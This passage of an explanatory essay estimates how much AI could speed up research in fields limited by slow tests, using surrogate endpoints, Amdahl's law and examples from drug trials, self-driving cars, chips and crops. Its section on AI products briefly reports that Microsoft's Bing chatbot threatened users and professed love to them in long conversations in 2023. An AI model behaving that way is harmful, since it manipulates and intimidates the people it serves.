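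The qualification took 12 years, although doctors had measured bone density routinely since the 1980s and nobody had to run a new trial. Academics started the project, SABRE, in 2013 and spent about five years tracking down data on more than 150,000 participants in some 50 old trials. The data were scattered among companies that had merged or sold their drugs. The academics first applied to the FDA in 2018, and the agency took seven more years to reach a decision. The project had about $2 million in funding, less than 1% of the cost of a typical fracture trial. An AI system could have merged and analysed the datasets quickly, but most of the delay came from legal negotiations, limited funding and regulatory review.

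A surrogate can also fail to predict the outcome it stands in for. IFP describes a 1990s trial in which fluoride raised bone density but did not reduce fractures, because it also made bone more brittle.

In the best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint, drugs that improved the surrogate increased deaths. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after checking that a drug suppressed their extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, more than double the rate among patients taking a placebo (26 of 743).

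A surrogate that works for older drugs may fail for an AI-designed drug with a new mechanism. IFP considers fluoride an exception because it changed the chemistry of bone directly, and argues that today's animal tests would have caught the problem. That argument is reasonable for bone, which researchers can remove from an animal and test for strength. Catching such a problem would be harder for diseases such as Alzheimer's, which animal models reproduce poorly.

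Shorter, smaller trials that rely on surrogates are also less likely to detect harms. Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib reduced fractures in a programme that lasted 12 years and enrolled more than 16,000 women, but the company abandoned the drug after finding that it raised the risk of stroke. A two-year trial of 1,000 women would probably have shown an excellent effect on bone density and missed the stroke risk, leaving doctors to discover it after approval.

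### How the COVID-19 vaccine trials went so fast

COVID-19 vaccine developers took about 11 months to get from the virus's genetic sequence to an authorised product, compared with a previous record of four years for a vaccine (Aaronson, *My vaccine crackpottery*). Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. More than 43,000 people took part in the trial. Of the 170 COVID-19 cases in the main analysis, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group.

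The vaccine worked extremely well, as Amodei's argument requires, but the quick answer also depended on how fast the virus was spreading, with 170 participants falling ill within months. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long. It also helped that volunteers were plentiful, the vaccine protected people within weeks, and the illness appears within days of infection.

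Money and organisation removed most of the other delays. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally run one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Researchers had also spent years studying related coronaviruses, so they knew which protein to target.

Amodei suggests regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. But even with the virus spreading rapidly, the main trial took more than three months to produce its first results. To decide sooner, regulators would have had to rely on antibody levels, a surrogate that nobody had validated for this disease, or on trials that deliberately infected volunteers.

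The FDA also asked for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the last dose. That was enough to detect common early reactions, but not the rare cases of heart inflammation in young men that emerged in 2021.

### The record of AI-designed drugs

Some drugs designed with AI or other advanced computation have produced good results in patients. Insilico Medicine's rentosertib treats a disease that scars the lungs, and AI helped to choose both the protein it blocks and the molecule. In a phase 2 trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20 millilitres. Only about 18 patients took that dose, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the result. Insilico had begun testing the drug in people by early 2022 and published these results in June 2025.

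Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as AI-designed depends partly on the definition. In December 2025, Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, which measured patients' skin after 16 weeks. At that point, no regulator had approved a drug with an AI-designed molecule.

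*IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) describes a "tantalizing benefit" for programmes that use AI, which the institute's report found had higher success rates. IQVIA sells trial services and has an interest in the technology, but an earlier academic count also suggested higher success rates. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1, and 4 of 10 in phase 2. The phase 1 result is better than the FDA's usual 70%. The phase 2 result is close to the usual 33%, and with only ten drugs the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

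If those rates held and phase 3 didn't change, nine or ten of every hundred drugs entering trials would pass phase 3, instead of six or seven. That would increase the number of drugs that pass by about half without shortening any individual trial.

### What recent reforms change

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities. Its target is to review drugs with a voucher in one to two months instead of the usual ten or so. This could save a drug about eight months, which is small next to ten years of development, and only selected drugs get a voucher.

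In February 2026 the agency's leaders said that it would by default require one pivotal trial, backed by other evidence, instead of two. This mostly saves money, but it also saves time when patients are scarce and the two trials would compete for them. Draft guidance from January 2026 also encourages Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. A trial can then be smaller if the earlier evidence is good, but researchers still have to follow patients for as long as the outcome takes to appear.

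Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her that hospitals there begin dosing patients about twice as fast. The FDA reviews an application to start trials in only 30 days, so most of the time saved would have to come from less paperwork and simpler manufacturing rules. The benefit could still be large for therapies that need many small trials in a row, as CAR-T did, because each round would start sooner.

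Amodei expects AI to discover drugs so quickly that the approval process gets "jammed up". In the interview with Patel, he suggested that regulators could drop some requirements designed for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects. The sample-size formula supports his suggestion for proof of benefit, but safety is different because even a drug that cures everyone in a three-month trial has only a three-month safety record.

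## How much does a fixed delay limit total speed-up?

If AI speeds up every part of a project except one wait, that wait soon takes up most of the project's time. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, used the same arithmetic to argue against building computers out of many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and these seemed to have to run one after another. Amdahl thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, a computer would then run only five to seven times as fast.

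Amdahl's paper has no equations, but the argument became a formula known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of a project's time *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of five years of work and five years of waiting for patients' outcomes. If AI does the work ten times as fast, the work takes six months and the project takes 5.5 years. If AI does the work instantly, the project still takes five years. The table shows the same calculation for shorter and longer waits.

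| Fixed wait in a ten-year project | Total if the rest is 10 times as fast | Total if the rest is 100 times as fast | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.9 years | 1.09 years | 10 times |
| 5 years | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 2 times |
| 8 years | 8.2 years | 8.02 years | 1.25 times |

With a five-year wait, increasing the speed-up of the other work from tenfold to unlimited saves only six months, half as much time as shortening the wait by a year.

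A typical phase 3 trial and the FDA's review together take roughly 45 months, and about 10 of those are follow-up after the last patient joins. If the follow-up were the only part that couldn't be shortened, the whole process could go at most 4.5 times as fast. If the review also kept its present length, the limit would be a little over twice as fast.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical three-year laboratory project with 24 months of thinking and writing, nine months of laboratory work and three months of biological waiting. In their most optimistic scenario, AI does the thinking and writing 100 times as fast and robots do the laboratory work 25 times as fast. The project then takes 3.6 months, and the unchanged three-month wait rises from 8% of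 the total to 83%. Cutting a month from the wait would shorten this accelerated project by more than a quarter, compared with less than 3% for the original.

If AI speeds up only the thinking, the project still takes about a year, mostly because of laboratory work that robots could in principle do faster. The tenfold gain also depends on the biological wait being short. If that wait took 12 of the 36 months, the project could go at most three times as fast. Seven of the eight senior researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed thought even the 25-fold gain in running experiments was too high.

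Large gains on one task can therefore make little difference to a whole project. Synopsys, which makes chip design software, has reported speed-ups of up to 50 times for one part of the design process. But Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, calculates that if the work that takes up a fifth of a chip's development time became 20 times as fast, development as a whole would be only 1.235 times as fast.

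### When one test has to follow another

Many projects have to wait more than once. A serial round is one cycle of design, test and learning that must finish before the next can begin. If a project needs *k* serial rounds and each includes a wait of *L*, then

total time ≥ k × L

Five rounds with a two-year wait take at least ten years. If a faster test cuts each wait by 60%, to about ten months, the minimum falls to four years. It also falls to four years if the wait stays the same but the researchers need only two rounds. Greater intelligence therefore helps even when the wait is fixed, because researchers who choose better designs and learn more from each test need fewer rounds. With both the faster test and only two rounds, the minimum would be about 19 months.

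In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly at Google had AI agents design aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen protein. In each of three rounds, the agents proposed about 1,000 candidates, and a laboratory returned results in about ten days. For thrombin, a protein involved in blood clotting, the share of new designs that bound rose from 0% to 26% and then 42%. The standard method for finding aptamers puts random molecules through 8 to 15 rounds of selection and reveals little about why any of them fail.

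The agents needed the tests to find their mistakes. Their first thrombin designs failed because the strands stuck to the standard sequences at their own ends. In the second round, most designs that bound to myoglobin, a muscle protein, also stuck to other proteins. The agents traced this to one type of folded shape and largely dropped it, and the share of myoglobin binders that were specific to it recovered from 19% to 72%. Cutts and colleagues also checked whether any of 12 software scores could have predicted the third-round binders. Most did no better than chance, and the two useful ones measured only how well the DNA folded and used no information about the protein. The agents' entirely new thrombin designs still bound weakly, so a useful product would probably take more rounds.

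Where prediction works better, one round of testing can be enough for a particular step. *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports that the AI model Chai-2 produced at least one working binder for half of 52 antibody targets, with no more than 20 designs tested per target. The laboratory work took under two weeks. But binding is only an early test, and later rounds have to show whether an antibody helps patients.

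Using predictions to skip rounds is harder in a long series of experiments. *TadA-Bench* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on records from 31 rounds of laboratory evolution of TadA, an enzyme used in gene editing. The models received the results of earlier rounds and had to rank variants that appeared only in later ones. They did much worse at this than when the researchers split the data at random, where they did well. Data on a wider range of variants seemed to help more than extra data on similar ones, so a well-designed early round might still make a later one unnecessary.

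### How few rounds could be enough?

Mathematicians have worked out the minimum number of rounds for some simplified problems. In one, doctors must treat *T* patients and have several treatments whose average benefits they don't know. The regret is the total benefit lost compared with giving everyone the best treatment. If the doctors can adjust after every patient, the regret grows roughly as the square root of *T*. If they must treat patients in *M* batches, and see results only at the end of each batch, *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) shows that the regret grows roughly as

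T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

For 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives 10,000 for one batch, 464 for two, 193 for three and 136 for four. Adjusting after every patient gives 100, so three batches provide most of the benefit of 10,000 separate rounds. *Batched bandit problems* (2015), motivated mainly by clinical trials, had already found that a very small number of batches comes close to the best possible result.

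These doctors know from the start which treatments they are choosing between. Parallel tests help much less when each result shows where to look next. Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, studies a search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface with sharp creases and *n* adjustable settings. If the search has fewer than about n^(1/3) rounds, running a very large number of tests in each round does no better than testing one point per round. For a million settings, that threshold is on the order of 100 rounds.

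Medical research includes both kinds of problem. Comparing twenty finished drugs resembles the doctors' choice, so a few large trials could settle it. Inventing a new type of therapy is more like searching the surface. The designers of CAR-T, for example, had to see the first engineered cells fade in patients before they knew what to fix. AI could reduce the number of rounds such work needs, but extra laboratories alone would not.

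### More results or earlier results

A hundred four-year trials run in parallel still take four years, but they produce a hundred results instead of one. Throughput, the number of projects finished per year, can rise enormously while the time to any one result stays the same.

The same distinction led to a reply to Amdahl, Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), which reported results from a computer with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work in three engineering programs had to run in sequence, which by Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to between 110 and 200 times. Gustafson's team achieved more than 1,000 times by giving the machine much larger problems, reasoning that people with more computing power usually take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI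 agents, which can help people get through more routine problems in the same time even when a new problem still has to wait for human thought.

Suppose a field starts ten five-year trials a year and gets ten results a year. In January 2027, AI and new funding raise the number of new trials to 100 a year. For the next five years the field still gets ten results a year, because they come from trials that began before 2027. After that it gets 100 a year. Over the decade it gets 550 results instead of 100, although each trial still takes five years. To get 1,000 results in that decade, a century's worth at the old rate, it would have to start 190 trials a year. If the trials took ten years each, none of the extra ones would finish within the decade.

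The calculation counts trial results but doesn't account for whether they build on each other. If each generation of treatments depends on five-year results from the last, a decade has time for only two generations, however many trials run at once, and a century has time for twenty. The field could therefore produce a century's worth of trial results in a decade and still be eighteen generations behind where it would be after a century of research.

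Amodei guesses that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on each other in this way. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could repurpose it. Realising this sooner could have brought the tool forward by many years. This is one reason he forecasts that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

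For medicine, the forecast also relies on "a few tries" per treatment at about a year each. Three tries fit easily into a decade at that pace, but take twelve years if each lasts four. The disagreement over how short trials can become therefore matters more, because every try repeats the delay. Teslo adds that AI needs detailed data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can design good drugs. Trials, which can take years for chronic diseases, would then delay improvements in drug design too.

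Other fields could advance in the meantime. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that overall technological progress depends on the average across fields, so the world could see a century's worth of progress in a decade even if medicine made none. Economic models of weak links, covered in a later section, give reasons to doubt that fast fields can make up for slow ones so easily.

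### Where the formulas mislead

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between work that can speed up and work that can't. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that this assumption doesn't fit modern computers. It can also be wrong for research, where a new method may replace the slow test. For example, replacing a five-year fracture trial with a two-year trial of bone density lowers the minimum length of an osteoporosis project from five years to two. Amdahl admitted that engineers had overcome every earlier bottleneck in computing, even though nobody could easily foresee how.

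*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a very capable AI might shorten or avoid the slow step by finding the answer in existing data, inventing a faster test or combining several tests in one experiment. The essay's example is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule after better methods and equipment let researchers map most of the genome in the final two years. This shows that people can remove bottlenecks in measurement. It is weaker evidence that they can shorten the wait for a disease to develop, because the genome already existed when the project began.

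The slow part can also get longer. Wang warns that AI can propose more chip designs than engineers and their tools can check, which can reduce the number of accepted changes. More staff and equipment would shorten the queue of designs waiting to be checked.

Adding up the stages of a project can overstate how much AI could speed it up, because in real projects the stages overlap. Suppose two of the five years of other work in the ten-year example already happen during the five-year wait. The project then takes eight years today, and even unlimited AI could only shorten it to five, making it 1.6 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

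Finally, people may act before the final result arrives. Suppose that a treatment needs two rounds of five years each, but a reading after one year predicts the five-year result correctly 80% of the time. A team that starts the second round after a promising early reading finishes in six years if the reading was right. If it was wrong, the team learns this after five years, restarts the second round and finishes after ten. The average is 6.8 years, and starting early never takes longer than the ten years needed if the team waits for each result.

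The consequences of a wrong guess depend on the field. Physicists could build on Einstein's general theory of relativity before the eclipse observations of 1919 confirmed it, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. According to the essay, the designers of GPS satellites prepared for the theory to be right or wrong, with one clock that used it and one that didn't. If a drug team guesses wrong, it wastes a trial, and the patients in that trial may have taken a harmful drug for up to four years.

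## Which fields can AI speed up most, and which stay tied to the calendar?

How much of a project's time AI can save depends largely on how people in that field test their ideas. Fields differ in how long it takes to run the shortest test that answers the question people care about, whether many tests can run at once, whether there is an accelerated test that people have good reason to trust, and how much waiting remains even then.

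### Mathematics and software

A mathematician or a program can look for errors in a proof as soon as it is written, without waiting for anything to happen in the world, which helps to explain how fast mathematics moved in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. People and AI models had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record was four in a year, so the annualized rate was 16 times the record.

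Many errors also surface quickly. OpenAI released articles on 372 open problems in October, and *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the company retracted three and revised 14 within a day. Other mistakes may take longer to find, because only 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

Failed attempts cost little, so a model can try thousands of problems at once. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, of which 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If every attempt cost $1,000, the total would be about $4 million, less than 1% of the cost of one osteoporosis trial. It could be higher if the model worked longer on the problems it failed to solve.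 Similarly, Willison (2026) points out that when OpenAI announced ten earlier results costing under $2,000 each, it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

Putting a theorem to use takes longer than checking it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find some.

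Software is nearly as quick to test, since a program can run thousands of checks in minutes. Some faults appear only after long use, but engineers can often reproduce them quickly. In 2015 US regulators warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all electrical power if its generators' control units stayed on for 248 days, because a counter in their software would overflow. An engineer who suspects such a fault can set the counter forward and see the result at once. Faults that depend on how people behave are harder to reproduce, so companies often release an update to a small share of users first and monitor it for a few days.

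### Self-driving cars and rare events

A self-driving car can't learn everything in a simulator. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and within a few hours played better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let developers test them in more realistic conditions and so collect better data. That process took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of testing.

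The remaining problem is that serious crashes are rare. In the United States in 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles of driving. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, by the rule of three, that its death rate was no higher. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates the distances needed to answer this question and two harder ones, all at 95% confidence.

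| What the test has to show | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's true rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would need 12.5 years without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers, and about 500 years to show that its rate was 20 percent lower. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before the public began to use the cars.

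Real fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver by October 2023 (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*). The total reached 170.7 million by December 2025 and 271 million by the end of June 2026 (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). Waymo drove about 100 million miles in those six months, which would have taken the imaginary fleet more than four years. At that pace, it would take a fleet ten months to drive the 161 million miles needed for the third question about injuries.

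Injury data already show a large difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's safety page, which covers miles up to December 2025, gives 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.90 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the miles Waymo drove, that is about 121 crashes instead of 666. Crashes with a serious injury or a death number about 3 instead of 38. Waymo had already adjusted the 3.90 rate for crashes that human drivers don't report, although Carscoops suggests that this underreporting makes the cars even safer than the figures show.

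An independent study found a smaller but still large gap. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', at 1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The gap was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Electrek reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's cars may have had an easier mix of roads.

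The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's 271 million miles nearly match the 275 million in the table, but the table's figure assumes that nobody dies, and by 2025 other drivers had caused fatal crashes that involved Waymo cars. At 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion miles, or less than six years if its annual mileage doubled every year. But if the cars prevent 80% of deaths, only about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer than people. Human driving over that distance would lead to about six deaths, while the cars would most likely have two or fewer. Waymo could reach that distance by early 2028 at its current pace.

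More miles don't remove every delay. The independent study, *Rise of the machines*, came out in July 2026 but covered crashes only up to 2024. Its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and judge from written descriptions which crashes were serious enough to count. The abstract calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Language models could probably do much of that reading, but they couldn't supply the mileage figures that IIHS says Waymo's competitors don't publish. Software updates are a further problem because miles driven by an older version are only partial evidence about a new one.

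### Heat tests for chips and materials

A chip may have to work for ten years, and its maker can't wait that long to find out whether it will. Many kinds of damage come from chemical reactions or the slow movement of atoms, and both speed up with heat. Engineers therefore run chips hot and use the Arrhenius equation to work out how much faster they age:

acceleration = exp[ (E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) ]

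Here *E* is the activation energy, the barrier the damaging process has to overcome, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. *T₁* is the temperature in normal use and *T₂* is the temperature in the test, both in kelvin.

Suppose a chip normally runs at 55°C (328 K) and is tested at 125°C (398 K), with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for chips. Then E/k is about 8,120 K and 1/328 − 1/398 is about 0.000536, so the test speeds up aging by a factor of exp(4.35), or about 78. A 1,000-hour test, which takes six weeks, is equivalent to nearly nine years of use.

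The answer depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the acceleration is only 22, and the same six weeks represent two and a half years. Engineers can check by testing at several temperatures. If one process causes all the failures, a plot of the logarithm of the time to failure against 1/T is a straight line. They also need to test enough chips. Under a common industry standard, they test 231 from three production lots. Even if none fail, the rule of three implies that up to about 1.3% of chips could still fail within the period that the test represents.

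Using heat to speed up aging tests can mislead when the heat causes a different kind of failure or hides the one that matters. A plastic that lasts for decades at room temperature may soften at 100°C, which shows nothing about how it ages. Fast-moving electrons can damage transistors, and in many older designs they do more damage at low temperatures, so a hot test understates the damage.

Overloading a part can mislead in the same way. In the 1950s de Havilland pressurised a section of its Comet airliner's cabin far beyond normal levels to prove its strength. This stretched the metal around the windows and made it more resistant to cracking. Engineers then tested the same section for fatigue by pressurising it repeatedly, and it survived more than 15,000 cycles. Two Comets in service broke up in 1954 after roughly 1,290 and 900 flights. The repeated cycling was sound, because metal fatigue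 depends mainly on the number of flights rather than how many years they span, and manufacturers still use it to test decades of flying in much less time.

Some types of gravel react with cement and crack the concrete in a bridge or dam after five to twenty years. One standard test for this reaction soaks small mortar bars in a hot alkaline solution for about two weeks, and another keeps larger pieces of concrete warm and damp for a year. Engineers trust the one-year test more because the two-week test rejects some gravel that performs well in real structures and passes some that later cracks them.

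AI can help by finding early signs of later failure. In 2019 Severson, Attia and colleagues trained a model on 124 lithium-ion cells, whose lives ranged from 150 to 2,300 charging cycles. The model predicted a new cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9%. The group then used such predictions to find which of 224 fast-charging methods wear cells out least, in 16 days instead of more than 500. However, the cells were all of one type, and the researchers cycled them continuously, whereas a car battery also ages while the car is parked.

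A wafer of advanced chips spends roughly three months in the factory because machines build up its layers one after another. A 2024 industry survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens found that only about one design in seven was ready for production without a further manufacturing run. Suppose a new chip takes 30 months: 21 for design and checking, six for two manufacturing runs and three for testing. If AI cuts the design work to two months and makes the second run unnecessary, the total falls to eight months, and the project goes nearly four times as fast.

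### Faster bacteria and faster crops

Biologists can sometimes replace a slow organism with a faster one. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* explains that most experiments in molecular biology require copying DNA inside bacteria, which takes up to a week. The usual bacterium, *E. coli*, divides about every 20 minutes, while a species from a salt marsh doubles every 9.4 minutes. Bacteria that grew twice as fast could shorten each experiment by a day or two. Biologists can make this swap because the bacteria are only a tool for copying DNA. A researcher studying how human cells behave has to wait for the cells themselves, which divide about once a day.

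Crop breeders can make the plants themselves develop faster. To create a new wheat variety, a breeder crosses two parents and lets the offspring fertilise themselves for several generations, until the plants breed true. Each generation halves the share of genes that still vary within a plant, so about 3% vary after five generations. Growing these generations in a field usually takes years.

Speed breeding keeps plants under lamps for about 22 hours a day at a steady, mild temperature, which makes them flower early. Breeders save a few more weeks by harvesting the seeds before they are fully ripe and drying them. In 2018 Watson, Ghosh and colleagues reported up to six generations a year for spring wheat, barley, chickpea and pea, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse. But winter wheat still needs weeks of cold before it will flower, and long days delay flowering in crops such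 as rice and soybean, so they need a different lighting schedule.

Plants grown under lamps can't show how a variety will yield in a drought or a wet summer. Breeders can plant trials at many sites in one year to sample different soils and weather, but they usually want several seasons, and in Britain the official tests alone take at least two years. Suppose a new variety takes one year for crossing, five for inbreeding and four for field trials. Speed breeding reduces the total from ten years to about six. If AI could also predict yields well enough to halve the field trials, the total would fall to about four. Fruit trees benefit less, because an apple seedling may not bear fruit for five years or more.

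### Acute disease, chronic disease and ageing

In medicine, trials for acute illnesses can produce results within weeks. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and measured deaths within 28 days. By mid-June its researchers had reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among hospital patients who needed oxygen. Thousands of patients enrolled at many hospitals, so the 28-day follow-up soon became a large part of the remaining wait.

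Chronic disease and prevention depend more on surrogate endpoints. One of the best is the abnormal growths that precede cervical cancer, which is nearly always caused by human papillomavirus (HPV). The cancer usually takes decades to develop after infection, but doctors can detect the growths much earlier. They were a trustworthy surrogate because biologists knew that the cancer develops through them. The FDA approved the first HPV vaccine in 2006 because it prevented these growths. A Swedish study of 1.67 million girls and women provided direct evidence on cancer in 2020, 14 years after the approval. It found 88% less cervical cancer among those vaccinated before age 17.

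Ageing has no surrogate as good as that. Researchers can test drugs on mice, which live for two or three years. In 2009 the US Interventions Testing Program reported that the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice even when treatment began late in life, but nobody knows whether it does the same for people. Several "epigenetic clocks" estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. They predict illness and death fairly well across a population, but that doesn't prove a drug that slows the clock will lengthen life. Different clocks can also give different results. After a two-year trial of calorie restriction called CALERIE, one clock showed slightly slower ageing, while two others showed no significant change.

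Some ageing treatments can be tested in a few years. About 3% of people in their mid-seventies die each year, so a trial with roughly 5,200 of them could show within about four years whether a drug cut deaths by a fifth. A treatment that people must start at 40 would take much longer to test, because few participants would die or fall seriously ill for decades. AI could find better candidates for both kinds of treatment, but only a validated proxy for death or serious illness would greatly shorten the second kind of trial.

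### Education and social policy

Researchers testing education and social policies often have to wait for children to grow up. Between 1994 and 1998, a US experiment called Moving to Opportunity offered poor families vouchers to move to better neighbourhoods. Early studies found little effect on the parents' earnings. About two decades after the first moves, Chetty, Hendren and Katz found that children who moved before age 13 earned 31% more in their mid-twenties than similar children whose families received no voucher.

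Early test scores are a quick proxy for a preschool programme's long-term effects, but they can be misleading. In Tennessee, researchers followed 2,990 children whose families had applied for free preschool places, many of which the state gave out by lottery. At the end of the preschool year, the children who had won a place had higher test scores than the others. Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues reported in 2022 that by the sixth grade those children had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems.

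Combining several early measurements may work better. Athey, Chetty and colleagues used people's employment in the first 18 months after a Californian job training programme to predict its effect over nine years, and the prediction was close to the actual effect. Machine learning could extend this to more programmes. However, the method assumes that the early measurements capture every way the programme affects the later outcome, and the test scores in Tennessee did not.

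Researchers can run trials in many schools or villages at once, but they can't do the same with tax systems or constitutions, because a country has only one of each. According to the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the social costs of experimenting on people and organisations also put hard limits on how fast anyone can learn from them. For example, a trial that gives pupils a school year of bad teaching harms them even if the researchers learn a lot from it.

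### AI products

AI products have both fast and slow feedback. Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to testers on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users or declared its love for them. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the developers evidently had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. Users published examples within days, and on 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. The fault was easy to recognise and appeared within a single conversation, and many people were using the product at once, as with the clots after COVID-19 vaccines.

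Effects on users' habits or mental health take much longer to detect. Loneliness and depression are common without chatbots, so individual cases reveal little about whether a chatbot was the cause, just as individual heart attacks revealed little about rofecoxib. In 2025 Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use with 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how much to use it, so the loneliness may have come first. A four-week trial also can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot daily from age 12 to 20. By the time researchers know, the developer will have replaced the model many times, and researchers will have to judge whether the result still applies.

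### The fields compared

Most long waits occur because the outcome being studied is either rare or slow to appear. If it is rare, like a fatal crash, researchers can shorten the wait by observing more cars, patients or users. If it is slow to appear, like ageing or a child's later earnings, they need a valid proxy, such as a heat test that causes the same failure as years of use, or an early change that reliably leads to the later outcome.

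The last column of the table gives rough estimates of how much sooner a typical project could get a reliable answer than it could have in about 2024.

| Field | Shortest valid test | Many at once? | Trustworthy accelerated test? | Wait that remains | Possible speed-up (estimate) and main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Minutes to weeks | Yes | Not needed | Almost none | 100 times or more, if AI both finds and checks proofs |
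| Software | Seconds to days | Yes | Yes, for most faults | Days of real use | 10–100 times, if automated tests catch most faults |
| Chip making | About six months | Yes | Yes, for known failures | One factory run and testing | 2–4 times, if AI shortens design and avoids a second run |
| Materials and structures | Weeks to decades | Yes | Only for known failures | Weeks to years | 2–10 times, if the test causes the same failure as normal use |
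| Self-driving cars | 161 million miles for injuries | Yes | Partly, in simulation | Months for injuries, years for deaths | 2–10 times, if fleets grow by that much |
| Annual crops | Several growing seasons | Yes | Yes for breeding, no for yield | Two to four seasons | 1.5–2.5 times, if breeders still need field trials |
| Acute disease | Days to months | Yes | Rarely needed | Months, mostly for safety | 3–10 times, if the effect is large and trial phases overlap |
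| Chronic disease and prevention | Two to ten years | Yes | For some diseases | One to five years | 1.3–3 times, with the higher end only if a surrogate exists |
| Ageing, treated from midlife | Decades | Yes | Not yet | Decades | About 1, or 5 or more with a valid proxy |
| Education and social policy | One year to decades | Sometimes | Rarely | Years to decades | 1–1.5 times, if adult outcomes are what matter |
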